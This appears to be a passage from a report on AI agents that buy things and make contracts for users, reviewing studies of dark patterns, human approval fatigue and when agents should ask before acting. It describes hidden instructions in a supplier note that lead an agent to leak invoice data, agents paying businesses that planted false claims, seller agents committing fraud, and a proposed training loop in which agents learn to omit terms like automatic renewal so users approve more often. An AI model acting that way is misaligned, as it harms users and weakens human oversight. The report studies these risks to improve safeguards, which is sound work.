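*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring this error. Tang and colleagues built 16 tasks on imitation shopping, social media and video sites and gave them to six agents. Each task contained one dark pattern, an interface design that misleads or pressures people. Four of the agents were general-purpose models working through a browser tool: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, were products designed to operate a computer.

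All six agents avoided the patterns that relied on urgency, shame or popularity, mostly without recognising them. They tended to take the first or cheapest suitable option regardless of the pressure. Defaults were a bigger problem. When a site had already ticked a box that allowed it to share the user's information, all four general-purpose models left it ticked, though two had noticed it. When a site slipped an extra item into the cart, the same four bought it, though one had noticed the duplicate. Operator and Claude Computer Use avoided the extra item and stopped to ask about the box.

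Tang and colleagues then tested human supervision with 22 people. Each did eight of the tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight, with the power to pause or reject its actions. Of those working alone, 33% avoided the ticked box, compared with 80% of those supervising. The figures were 70% and 100% for the extra item.

Tang and colleagues write that people did better as supervisors in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results table shows 10 improvements, four ties and two declines. With about 11 people per task in each group, one person's choice changes a result by roughly nine percentage points, so only the large differences mean much.

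The comparison is also with people working alone, and Operator had done well on its own. It avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask about the other five. Supervisors did worst on those five, with avoidance rates between 25% and 82%. They still did better than people working alone on four of them, and the gain on the ticked box was the largest for any of the 16 patterns. On the fifth, a site that made registration look compulsory, avoidance fell from 40% among people working alone to 25% among supervisors. Some supervisors avoided a dark pattern only by abandoning the task, which left them without what they wanted.

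A better model helps against some kinds of deception. When Bansal and colleagues let businesses put false claims or hidden instructions in their descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while several weaker models often paid the dishonest businesses.

The evidence is thinnest on the error that matters most for contracts, which is accepting the wrong terms. None of these experiments measures how often an agent accepts a non-refundable fare, a three-year term or an automatic renewal. The simulated negotiations were about price alone, and the mock shop had no terms to accept. Consent to data sharing is a reasonable stand-in, because sites also ask for it while the user is trying to get something else.

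### One error in many contracts

People's own mistakes vary, but users of the same model may all end up with the same one. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) gave shopping tasks to people and to agents that imitated them. Duplicates made up 45% of the products the agents selected, compared with 23% for the people. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, some brands of stapler never sold.

The shared error can also change when a model is updated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row of the page to the top. A user who had learned to distrust bottom-row choices would have had no warning of the change.

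Repetition can turn a trivial error into a serious one. If a purchasing agent misses a 2% saving on a $20 part, the firm loses 40 cents, which is too little to justify stopping the order. Over 10,000 such orders a week, it loses $4,000. *E-Commerce Bench* found something similar over its simulated year. When models bought the same item again from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 paid more than they would have if the prices they had already won had come in a random order. They were apparently not using an earlier good price to get another.

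### What a checkout summary would reveal

ChatGPT Wallet shows the user the merchant, the items, the total and the payment method before the agent pays. The table considers whether a screen like this would reveal the errors from the experiments and the non-refundable fare.

| Error | Could the user see it? | What would the screen have to add? |
|---|---|---|
| The price is over the budget | Yes | Nothing, though the budget beside it would help |
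| The cart has an extra item | Yes | Nothing |
| The user already owns the snowboard | Yes | Nothing |
| The agent never checked a feature | No | The seller's own description |
| A better offer was available | No | The alternatives the agent rejected |
| The agent consented to data sharing | No | The consents it gave |
| The fare is non-refundable | No | The main terms |
| The agent overpays slightly on every order | No | Past orders and market prices |

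The snowboard purchase is the best argument for asking a person. The agent had correctly worked out what its user liked, but only the user knew that he already had one. Software alone could catch the first error in the table by comparing the total with the budget. To catch the last five, the user would need more information, but each addition makes the screen longer and the user less likely to read all of it.

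### Would people have done better?

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) gave people and agents the same choices between products, whereas the three main studies of that year, on negotiation, the simulated market and the mock shop, did not test human buyers. People's choices shifted by 4 percentage points with the order of the products, 5 with ratings, 9.4 with price and 9.9 with persuasive nudges. For agents, the largest of these shifts was more than 90 points.

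That doesn't mean agents make ten times as many mistakes. The largest shift was Llama 4 Maverick's 93-point preference for the cheaper product, which is what many users would want if the products were otherwise similar. Changing a choice because of a nudge or the order of a list is harder to defend.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated classic experiments on double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both announce prices, with AI agents as the traders. Human traders usually settle on a price close to the one that balances supply and demand. The agents got there more slowly or not at all, so they missed more of the possible gains from trade.

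*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 agents in markets where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as with car repairs. When agents met only once and sellers had no liability, trade often broke down, and agents were generally much worse than people at establishing cooperation. When they met repeatedly, trade recovered, but buyers' agents looked mostly at price and sellers' agents got away with widespread fraud. This suggests that a firm should be more careful about letting an agent choose a repair service than a box of printer paper, because anyone can check the paper's quality on delivery.

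*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that an agent's choice is also an imperfect measure of what its user gains or loses. It cites two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, in which a persuasive chatbot made people much more likely to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. Yet when participants could swap their book for a dollar, the two groups did not differ significantly, which suggests that buyers can be steered and still be content with their purchase.

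### How close the simulations are to real shops

In some ways the simulations are harsher than real life. Zhu and colleagues deliberately included budgets that no seller could profitably accept. Their simulation also had no outside check on spending, whereas a card with a $200 limit can block a $250 payment even if the agent agreed to it. Allouah and colleagues told agents to choose for "a typical person" with no particular requirements, and a user who states a preference should get a better match. When told to put price first, the agents became more sensitive to it.

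Real shops are harder for agents in other ways. Tang and colleagues put a single dark pattern on each site, while a real checkout may combine several. The mock shop showed everything on one page, so agents didn't have to look for small print. Bansal and colleagues used invented businesses that never learned from earlier customers, but a real seller who discovered that agents favour the fastest reply would soon reply faster.

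*Project Deal* avoids many of these problems because people traded real belongings and had to accept the results. But the traders were colleagues who had volunteered, and nobody was trying to cheat them. Anthropic adds that it does not think people should use agents in the real world without any human sign-off, as this market did.

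## Do people review what they are asked to approve?

People usually don't review closely what they are asked to approve. Very few online shoppers open the terms they accept, and people who approve an AI agent's actions all day let nearly all of them through, including dangerous ones. They catch more bad requests when each request shows what the action will lead to, but in one experiment they still approved about a quarter of the bad ones.

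In the best-known study of online terms, *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Because the terms were easy to find, Bakos and colleagues concluded that the obstacle was reading and understanding them, and doubted that more prominent disclosure would help.

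Requiring users to confirm each contract therefore doesn't guarantee that they will read it. The software shoppers each had a long agreement to read and little chance of changing it, but they were not tired of repeated requests. Asking people less often may keep them alert, but it won't help those who would never open the agreement.

### Approving too often

Most of the evidence on approval fatigue comes from coding agents, which ask for permission far more often than shopping agents do. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

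Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve most of them, and the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Some of that difference is probably taste, since a user can dislike a safe plan. Still, it suggests that people engage more with a description of the planned work than with a single step.

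In a more direct test by Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic checker, blocked 89% of the same commands.

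Anthropic published these results while making auto mode the default, so it stood to benefit if human review looked unreliable. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people spending their own money might be more careful. More than four in five testers missed the dangerous command even early in a session, so fatigue explains only part of the failure.

If users catch few errors, asking for approval may not be worthwhile. In the example of the $1,200 non-refundable fare, asking saved an average of $30 per booking because users caught half the errors. If they caught only 13.6%, it would save about $8, less than the $15 that waiting might cost.

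People's own accounts are more favourable. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is an underestimate. Elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the 47.7% who said they read requests carefully.

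About three quarters of the practitioners looked more closely at requests to change or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so for unexpected requests. But the number of requests and tight deadlines made careful review harder. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," one interviewee said. Another described having three hours to deliver something, reading none of the code, and shipping it once it passed a test.

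Salerno and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. In most cases where the agent overstepped, a person had explicitly approved the action. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. A user might accept five automatic renewals only because they were in a hurry, and a shopping agent could wrongly record this as a preference for automatic renewal.

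### When review fails

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. They found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, which programmers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the agent did ask, but the request didn't tell the user what would happen. Six reports involved both problems.

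Both short and long approval requests can be uninformative. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. When a user told the coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file, it asked permission to run a dense chain of commands, and the user approved it along with future commands of that type.

These reports are not a representative sample. Only 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe possible attacks or weaknesses. The reports also can't show how often review works, because people rarely file one after refusing a bad command. Zhong and colleagues found other causes more often, with model errors in 168 reports and failures of the surrounding software's safeguards in 218. In many cases, then, other checks had already failed before the user's review did.

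### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions, but they don't necessarily stop supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of Claude's work), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

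Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop checking every step and intervene when something goes wrong. It acknowledges other explanations, such as experienced users setting harder tasks that need more input. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). The next most common reason was that Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). A higher interruption rate therefore shows that users are still involved, but it doesn't show that they are catching dangerous actions.

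Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it sells agents that such rules would slow down, but the evidence on fatigue also supports it.

Interrupting an agent works less well for contracts than for code. A programmer can watch the work, run the code and often restore an earlier version, but a shopper who interrupts an agent just after it has placed an order may already have a contract. Only 0.8% of the actions that Anthropic examined across its customers' agents appeared irreversible, but accepting a non-refundable fare would be irreversible. Shoppers who copied experienced programmers by approving everything automatically would lose the chance to review a contract before it is made, and interrupting the agent would do little to protect them.

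### Can careless approvals make agents worse?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at supervising them. They add that training could turn this into a feedback loop:

1. A tired or out-of-practice user approves proposals without checking them.
2. The developer counts each approval as a success and uses it to train the agent.
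3. The agent learns to write confident proposals that are easy to skim, because users approve these more often.
4. The new proposals give users even less reason to check.

Suppose users approve 70% of a shopping agent's subscription summaries that mention automatic renewal and 90% of those that don't. Training the agent on approvals would favour summaries that leave it out, even if nobody at the company wanted to hide anything.

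The evidence is strongest for the first step. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "irony of automation" that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Later research on automation found similar problems with attention and skill. Some newer evidence is weaker, including programmers' self-reports and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

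The later steps have indirect support. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and people tend to prefer and trust models that agree with them. Mitchell and colleagues' argument is plausible and worth testing, but they call the loop "potential" and ran no experiment on it. They also give no example of an agent that became harder to supervise because its developer trained it on careless approvals.

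Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The licence agreements are also a discouraging precedent, since software shoppers seem to have adapted to long terms by ignoring them.

Developers could weaken the loop by checking approvals against an independent measure before training on them. For a shopping agent, later returns, complaints and early cancellations would be better evidence of whether a purchase was good than the user's approval.

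### What makes a request informative?

Even an attentive person can't catch a problem that the approval request doesn't reveal. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a report, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user has no obvious reason to refuse.

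Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests to 80 volunteers, with 20 people per version. Each person made 12 decisions about email, documents or procurement. Half of the requests were legitimate, and half would have broken the user's instructions. Each version in the table builds on the one above it, except the last, which rearranges the facts in the third. This arrangement connects the relevant steps and states their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from the full invoice data.

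| What the request showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence seems to have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that stating the consequence reduced bad approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. Their 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the true effect could be zero. When the problem depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of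 30 bad requests with each version.

The benefit would also be smaller outside the experiment, where far fewer than half of requests are bad. At the rates in the table, if 10 in 1,000 requests were bad, people shown the fullest version would stop about three more bad actions than people shown the short description. They would also refuse about 58 more good ones and spend nearly five more hours deciding. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may pay less attention when violations are rare, so the number of bad actions stopped could be even lower.

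An agent that has gone wrong is a poor source for the statement of consequences. Hossain and colleagues instead used separate software that recorded what the agent did and ignored the agent's own description. In a test without human reviewers, the software detected 107 of 120 violations, so a reviewer who trusted it completely would sometimes approve a bad request because the warning was missing.

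### What a contract request could show

Suppose the office manager who told an agent to "get us a better deal on cleaning" works at a firm that pays $900 a month under a contract it can end at a month's notice. The agent finds a company that charges $780. In a conventional request, the agent might ask the manager to approve the new company at $780 a month. The manager would see a saving of $120 a month and probably agree. The table shows what a more informative request could include.

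| Item | What the manager would see |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | "Get us a better deal on cleaning" |
| Total commitment | $28,080 over three years |
| Duration | 36 months, then 12 more unless the firm gives 90 days' notice |
| Cancellation | No early exit |
| Changes from the mandate | The price is lower, as requested. The instruction did not mention a three-year term or automatic renewal |

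The total matters because a monthly price makes a long commitment look small. The last row is probably the most useful because it contains information the manager could not find in the contract. It compares the contract with what the manager asked for and identifies the decisions the agent made alone.

Other details follow from Hossain and colleagues' design principles. The request should quote the manager's words exactly, and each item should link to the clause that supports it. If the agent can't find the cancellation terms, the request should say so, because a blank space is easy to overlook. Approval should apply only to the version of the contract the manager saw, so if the cleaning company then changes the term to four years, the agent should have to ask again.

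Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action is reversible and reserving stronger warnings for actions that are hard to undo. For contracts, a three-year commitment would carry a stronger warning than a refundable hotel room at the same price. If every purchase carries the same warning, people will soon learn to ignore it.

The request should also cover related contracts. Suppose a firm requires approval for each supply order and has a monthly budget of $1,500. Its agent asks to place four orders of $450 each in one month. Each order looks reasonable on its own, but the fourth brings the total to $1,800. A request that shows only the current order is uninformative in the same way as the one about the auditor's report. Including a running total would fix this.

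A short request still has to leave out some terms. If the cleaning contract also limited the company's liability for theft to $500, the manager might care more about that than about the renewal clause. Whoever chooses which terms to include therefore decides what the manager is likely to notice. An agent's provider could choose them more fairly if it did not earn more when users approved.

### From coding to contracts

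The effect of repetition probably carries over to a purchasing manager who approves 80 orders a day, because it appears well beyond coding. Hossain and colleagues cite older research in which few people paid attention to permission screens on their phones, and people accepted consent pop-ups without much thought when the pop-ups looked like familiar boilerplate.

Most consumers approve contracts far less often than heavy users of coding agents approve actions. Someone who approves three purchases a week makes about 150 such decisions a year, while a heavy user of a coding agent can make that many in a day or two. Unread terms are therefore likely to be a bigger problem for consumers than fatigue. Consumers need a short request that includes the important terms, and asking them less often would achieve little by itself.

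Some evidence suggests that people review requests better when the requests are rare and the choice is visible. In Tang and colleagues' experiment with manipulative websites, people supervising an agent avoided a pre-ticked data-sharing box far more often than people working alone. Each supervisor watched only eight short tasks, and the agent had stopped to ask about the box. These conditions are much closer to approving an occasional purchase than to approving commands all day.

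Judging the result is harder for contracts than for code. A programmer can run a program and see whether it works, but a renewal clause may have no visible effect for three years. Anthropic similarly notes that checking an agent's work in law and finance can take considerable effort. Programmers also tend to know more about commands than shoppers know about contract terms. But a shopper knows things that no automatic checker can, such as whether they already own a snowboard.

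Some remedies for coding agents depend on being able to undo what the agent did. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them all together. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed less input from users. A shopping agent could similarly prepare a flight, hotel and insurance policy, then show the user the whole commitment and ask for approval once before buying anything. But the airline seat may sell out before the user approves, and the user may not be able to undo the purchase once the agent has made it.

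Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether people notice them. A firm could test its own contract reviewers this way by occasionally adding a fake contract with a term that its policy forbids, while making sure that no approval of it could reach a supplier. If most reviewers approved the fake, the firm would know that its approval step offered little protection. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could end up using the results to judge employees' performance.

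## How often should an agent stop and ask?

An agent should stop and ask when the loss that a review is likely to prevent is greater than the cost of the review. Most small purchases don't meet that test, and asking about them can make the reviewer miss a contract that needs review.

### The basic rule

Let p be the chance that a contract is bad and L the loss it would cause. Let q be the chance that a reviewer catches the problem, and c the cost of the review, including any delay. Asking is worthwhile when:

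p × q × L > c

Suppose one contract in 100 is bad, the reviewer catches 80% of the bad ones, and each review costs $2. The agent should ask whenever the possible loss is above $250. If a tired reviewer catches only 20%, the threshold rises to $1,000. The real numbers will vary with the agent, the reviewer and the type of contract.

The possible loss is often very different from the price. A $900 laptop with free returns might cost the user only $20 in wasted effort, while a $300 non-refundable ticket could cost the full $300. With the first set of numbers, a review of the laptop saves an average of 16 cents and a review of the ticket saves $2.40, so only the ticket is worth asking about.

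Delay can be the largest part of c. In the earlier flight example, delay made asking cost $15, which puts the threshold at $600. Mistaken refusals also add to c. If reviewers refuse 8% of good deals, the lowest rate in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, and each refused deal costs $10 to replace, every review costs about 80 cents more.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same rule for a reviewer who never makes a mistake. The agent should ask if its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L. If a review costs $2 (c) and a wrong decision loses $250 (L), the threshold is 99.2%, so even an agent that is 99% sure should ask.

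The rule changes if the person remakes the agent's decision instead of checking it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a small language model that can hand a task to a stronger one. The small model should hand over the task when its own chance of success is below q − c/L, where q is now the stronger model's chance of getting the whole task right. Suppose a busy manager would choose the right supplier 80% of the time and the agent 99%. Handing the choice to the manager would then make the result worse, however large the possible loss. Asking the manager to look for problems in the agent's choice could still help.

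### Why more requests can mean less protection

The rule treats each request separately, but the same person may have to answer many. Suppose a firm's agent makes 100 contracts a day and 1% of them are bad. Ten are large, with a possible loss of $5,000 each, and 90 are small, with a possible loss of $300 each. Each review costs $2.

| Contracts the agent asks about | Share of bad ones caught | Average loss prevented | Cost of review | Net benefit per day |
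|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 large ones | 80% | $400 | $20 | $380 |
| All 100, if the reviewer stays alert | 80% | $616 | $200 | $416 |
| All 100, if the reviewer tires | 20% | $154 | $200 | −$46 |

Each small contract passes the test on its own, because a review saves $2.40 and costs $2. But if the extra requests tire the reviewer, the firm loses $300 of protection on the large contracts and would be better off with no review at all. The cost of a request should therefore include the harm it does to other reviews. Evidence from coding agents suggests that this harm is real, though the drop probably won't be exactly from 80% to 20%.

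In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated the effect with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 safe and 83 dangerous enough to need approval or a ban. Software gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the agent asked about any action that reached a chosen score. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews. After that, each review reduced the chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

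| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the agent asked about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, asking about every action was never the safest policy. This result follows from the fatigue built into the simulation, and no human reviewers took part, so it can't show how quickly real people tire. The best shares of actions to ask about were high because two thirds of the actions were dangerous. If only one purchase in 100 is bad, the best share is probably far lower.

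Turan also calculated the best policy if reviewers never tired, counting the worst mistakes as 50 times as bad as an unnecessary question. That policy was to ask about almost everything. A developer who makes the same assumption about reviewers is likely to reach the same conclusion.

Reviewers may also disagree about what is dangerous. Turan had a language model play three reviewers and label the actions, and it called 87 of them safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer but only 45 as the "cautious" one. A firm therefore has to decide what counts as a bad contract before it can measure how many its reviewers catch.

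Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends two simpler measurements in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026): how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how long they take to respond. Few rejections could mean that reviewers approve everything or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. If reviewers also approve a 20-page contract in four seconds, the first explanation is much more likely.

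### Where to check in a long task

Booking a holiday takes an agent many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, the agent completes the whole task correctly only about 35% of the time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, works out where to place checks so that the user gets a correct result in the least time.

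They first observed eight people using three agents, and seven disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, people usually went back through the agent's steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited for it to redo the rest. Zhou and colleagues' model estimates how long each of these stages takes. For each possible checkpoint, the expected time is the sum of:

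- the time to check
- the chance that every step so far is right, multiplied by the time to finish the task
- for each step that could contain the first error, the chance of that error multiplied by the time to find it, fix it, redo the work and finish the task

The program works backwards from the final check and chooses the set of checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. In one five-step example, the steps had success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Once the user had verified the first step, the best schedule was to check after steps two, three and five. More reliable agents need fewer checks. In a 16-step task, the model placed a check after nearly every step if each step succeeded 70% of the time or less, and only one at the end if each succeeded 99% of the time.

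Zhou and colleagues then asked 48 people to supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person supervised every type of task twice, once with checks along the way and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 people (81%) preferred them. Each check also took 38% less time, since people had fewer steps to review.

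The shopping task had the largest time saving, at 17.4%, but the benefit depended heavily on when the agent went wrong. Intermediate checks shortened the task by about 29% if the error came early and about 2% if it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% if the error came late.

The study probably overstates the benefit for a reliable agent, because six of each person's seven trials contained an error. With fewer errors, people would find nothing in most checks. The model also assumes that people notice an error when they check. In the preliminary study, people missed the error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of those five trials were hotel bookings, where it was sometimes unclear whether the agent had made a mistake, for example when it chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links.

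For contracts, the bigger limitation is that Zhou and colleagues' model counts only time. It treats a wrong flight and a wrong brand of paper as equally serious if both take a minute to redo, even though the airline may keep the fare. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the model, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. In the holiday example, the most useful check would come just before the agent pays for the first non-refundable item, because until then the agent can change the plan cheaply.

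Users' preferences don't reliably show where checks are needed. One participant wanted frequent checks for planning a trip but only a final check for groceries. Many others also saw the shopping task as trivial, but agents often failed at it.

### Choosing what triggers a question

An agent rarely knows p or L exactly, so developers use visible signs that one of them is high. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, and suggests that users could also require approval for purchases above an amount they choose. The table compares six possible triggers for requiring approval of contracts.

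| Trigger | What it usually indicates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| High price | A larger loss | A cheap subscription that renews for years |
| Unfamiliar seller | A higher chance of a bad contract | Bad terms from a familiar seller |
| Unusual terms | A higher chance of a bad contract | Common terms that don't suit this user |
| Long duration | A larger loss | A non-refundable booking for tomorrow |
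| Irreversibility | A larger loss | A refundable purchase that nobody remembers to return |
| The agent's uncertainty | A higher chance of a bad contract | A mistake the agent is sure about |

IMDA's guidance gives making a payment as an example of an irreversible action, so a shopping agent that followed it literally would ask the user about every purchase. It would be better to treat a payment as irreversible only if the user can't get the money back.

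*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an agent should ask if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or the cost is above a set limit. This rule is easy to program, but any one condition is enough to stop the agent, so it would have to ask about a $3 non-refundable bus ticket. At the rates in the first example, reviewing that purchase would save about two cents. It makes more sense to treat irreversibility as a factor that increases the possible loss.

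A new seller is a good reason to ask once. CodeBuddy, a coding agent that IMDA uses as a case study, requires a trust check the first time a user connects it to a new server. A shopping agent could do the same with shops. If 5% of first orders went wrong instead of 1%, the threshold in the first example would fall from $250 to $50. But one approval shouldn't cover everything the shop sells. CodeBuddy can ask again when a command resembles one the user has already allowed but looks riskier. A shopping agent could ask again when a shop that has only sold the user paper offers a subscription.

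An agent has to read the terms to detect unusual ones. Stern and Greenwood suggest that agents compare each planned action with the applicable terms before a transaction, and prompt a person to review possible conflicts. The agent could also compare the terms with the user's earlier contracts. But an agent that looked only for unusual terms might never mention a common term that the user may not want, such as automatic renewal in a software subscription.

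### Can an agent tell when it is unsure?

An agent that could reliably estimate its own accuracy could ask only when it needed to. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on predictions such as whether a lender would approve a loan or a guest would cancel a hotel booking. Each model could act on its prediction or pass the decision to a person. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

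The models also differed in how accurate they had to be before they acted. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or ask when its accuracy was about 53%, but for the smaller GPT-5-nano that accuracy was 91%. A firm that changed models could therefore be asked for input far more or far less often without changing its instructions.

When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a wrong decision cost four times as much as asking, and had it reason for longer, the share of cases in which it correctly chose whether to act or ask rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. They also trained Qwen3.5-9B to do the calculation, and it made almost no mistakes when it was given an estimate of its accuracy. Without one, it made up an estimate and chose correctly only about 84% of the time. A model can learn the rule fairly easily, but it still needs a reliable value for p.

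Contracts require much finer estimates than these tests did. When an error costs four times as much as asking, the model should ask if its accuracy is below 75%. With a $2 review and a $250 loss, that threshold rises to 99.2%, so the model would have to tell 99% accuracy from 99.5%. None of the eight models is a current flagship, and newer ones may judge their own accuracy better. Still, an agent has good reason to ask when it is unsure, and feeling confident is only a weak reason to skip asking. Shaikh similarly finds, mathematically, that better estimates of success reduce costs more than a cleverer rule for acting on them.

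Some evidence suggests that agents ask more when a task is harder. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic adds that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

An agent can also respond to a warning without asking anyone. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, uses a separate program to check actions that need judgment. The program blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and explains why to the agent, which can often find a safer way to continue. By Cursor's count, only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user even once. A shopping agent that received a warning about a non-refundable fare could look for a refundable one first, and ask the user only if the refundable fare cost much more.

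### What a price limit misses

A price limit is the easiest trigger to understand, but it can stop the wrong contracts. Suppose an office's agent must ask before spending more than $100. It would have to ask before buying a $400 printer from the usual supplier, which accepts free returns. But if the limit applies to each payment, the agent could subscribe to a new company's software for $40 a month without asking, even though the two-year minimum term commits the office to $960.

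| | Printer | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Price the agent sees | $400 | $40 a month |
| Chance of a bad contract | 0.5% | 5% |
| Possible loss | $30 | $960 |
| Average saving from review, if the reviewer catches 80% | 12 cents | $38.40 |
| Does the $100 limit make the agent ask? | Yes | No |

The limit works better if it applies to the total commitment, which is $960 for the software. But if the subscription renews for another year, the seller charges the card another $480. The agent isn't making a purchase, so the limit doesn't prompt it to ask. The agent therefore also needs to ask at a set time, such as two weeks before the last day to cancel.

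A series of small purchases can get around a price limit in the same way. With a limit of $50 per order, an agent can place 20 orders of $45 in a week and spend $900 without asking. A weekly limit on total spending would prevent this, and such limits matter even more in markets where agents trade faster than people can follow.

Small orders may share a mistake. Suppose an agent places 50 orders a month for a part, each wrong order wastes $20, and a review catches 80% of mistakes. If 1% of orders are wrong and the mistakes are unrelated, reviewing one order saves an average of 16 cents, which doesn't justify a $2 review. But suppose instead there is a 1% chance that the agent has misunderstood the part number, which would make all 50 orders wrong and waste $1,000. Reviewing the first order would then save an average of $8. Checking the first order in a series carefully is often better than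 glancing at every one.

### Starting without a record

The rule needs numbers that nobody has for a new agent. The possible loss is usually the easier number to estimate, because the contract shows the price, the minimum term and any cancellation charge. But it won't show every consequence. For example, a wrong $20 part could stop a production line.

The chance of a bad contract is much harder to estimate. A firm would need about 300 contracts in a row without a serious mistake to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. The practical answer is to start with a low limit and raise it as the agent builds a record. Zhou and colleagues suggest a standard statistical method for this, which starts with an assumed success rate and updates it after each result.

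Suppose the firm begins as if the agent had already made ten contracts, one of them bad, so the estimated error rate is 10%. If a review costs $2 and the reviewer catches 80% of bad contracts, the agent asks before making any contract that could lose more than $25. After 90 good contracts, the estimated error rate falls to 1% and the threshold rises to $250. If the next contract is bad, the threshold drops to about $126.

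The starting assumption greatly affects how many good contracts the agent needs. If the firm began as if ten of 100 contracts had been bad, the agent would need 900 good ones to reach the $250 threshold. Zhou and colleagues leave open how much weight the starting assumption should have. A cautious firm could give it more weight when its agent makes many contracts, since the agent would reach 900 quickly.

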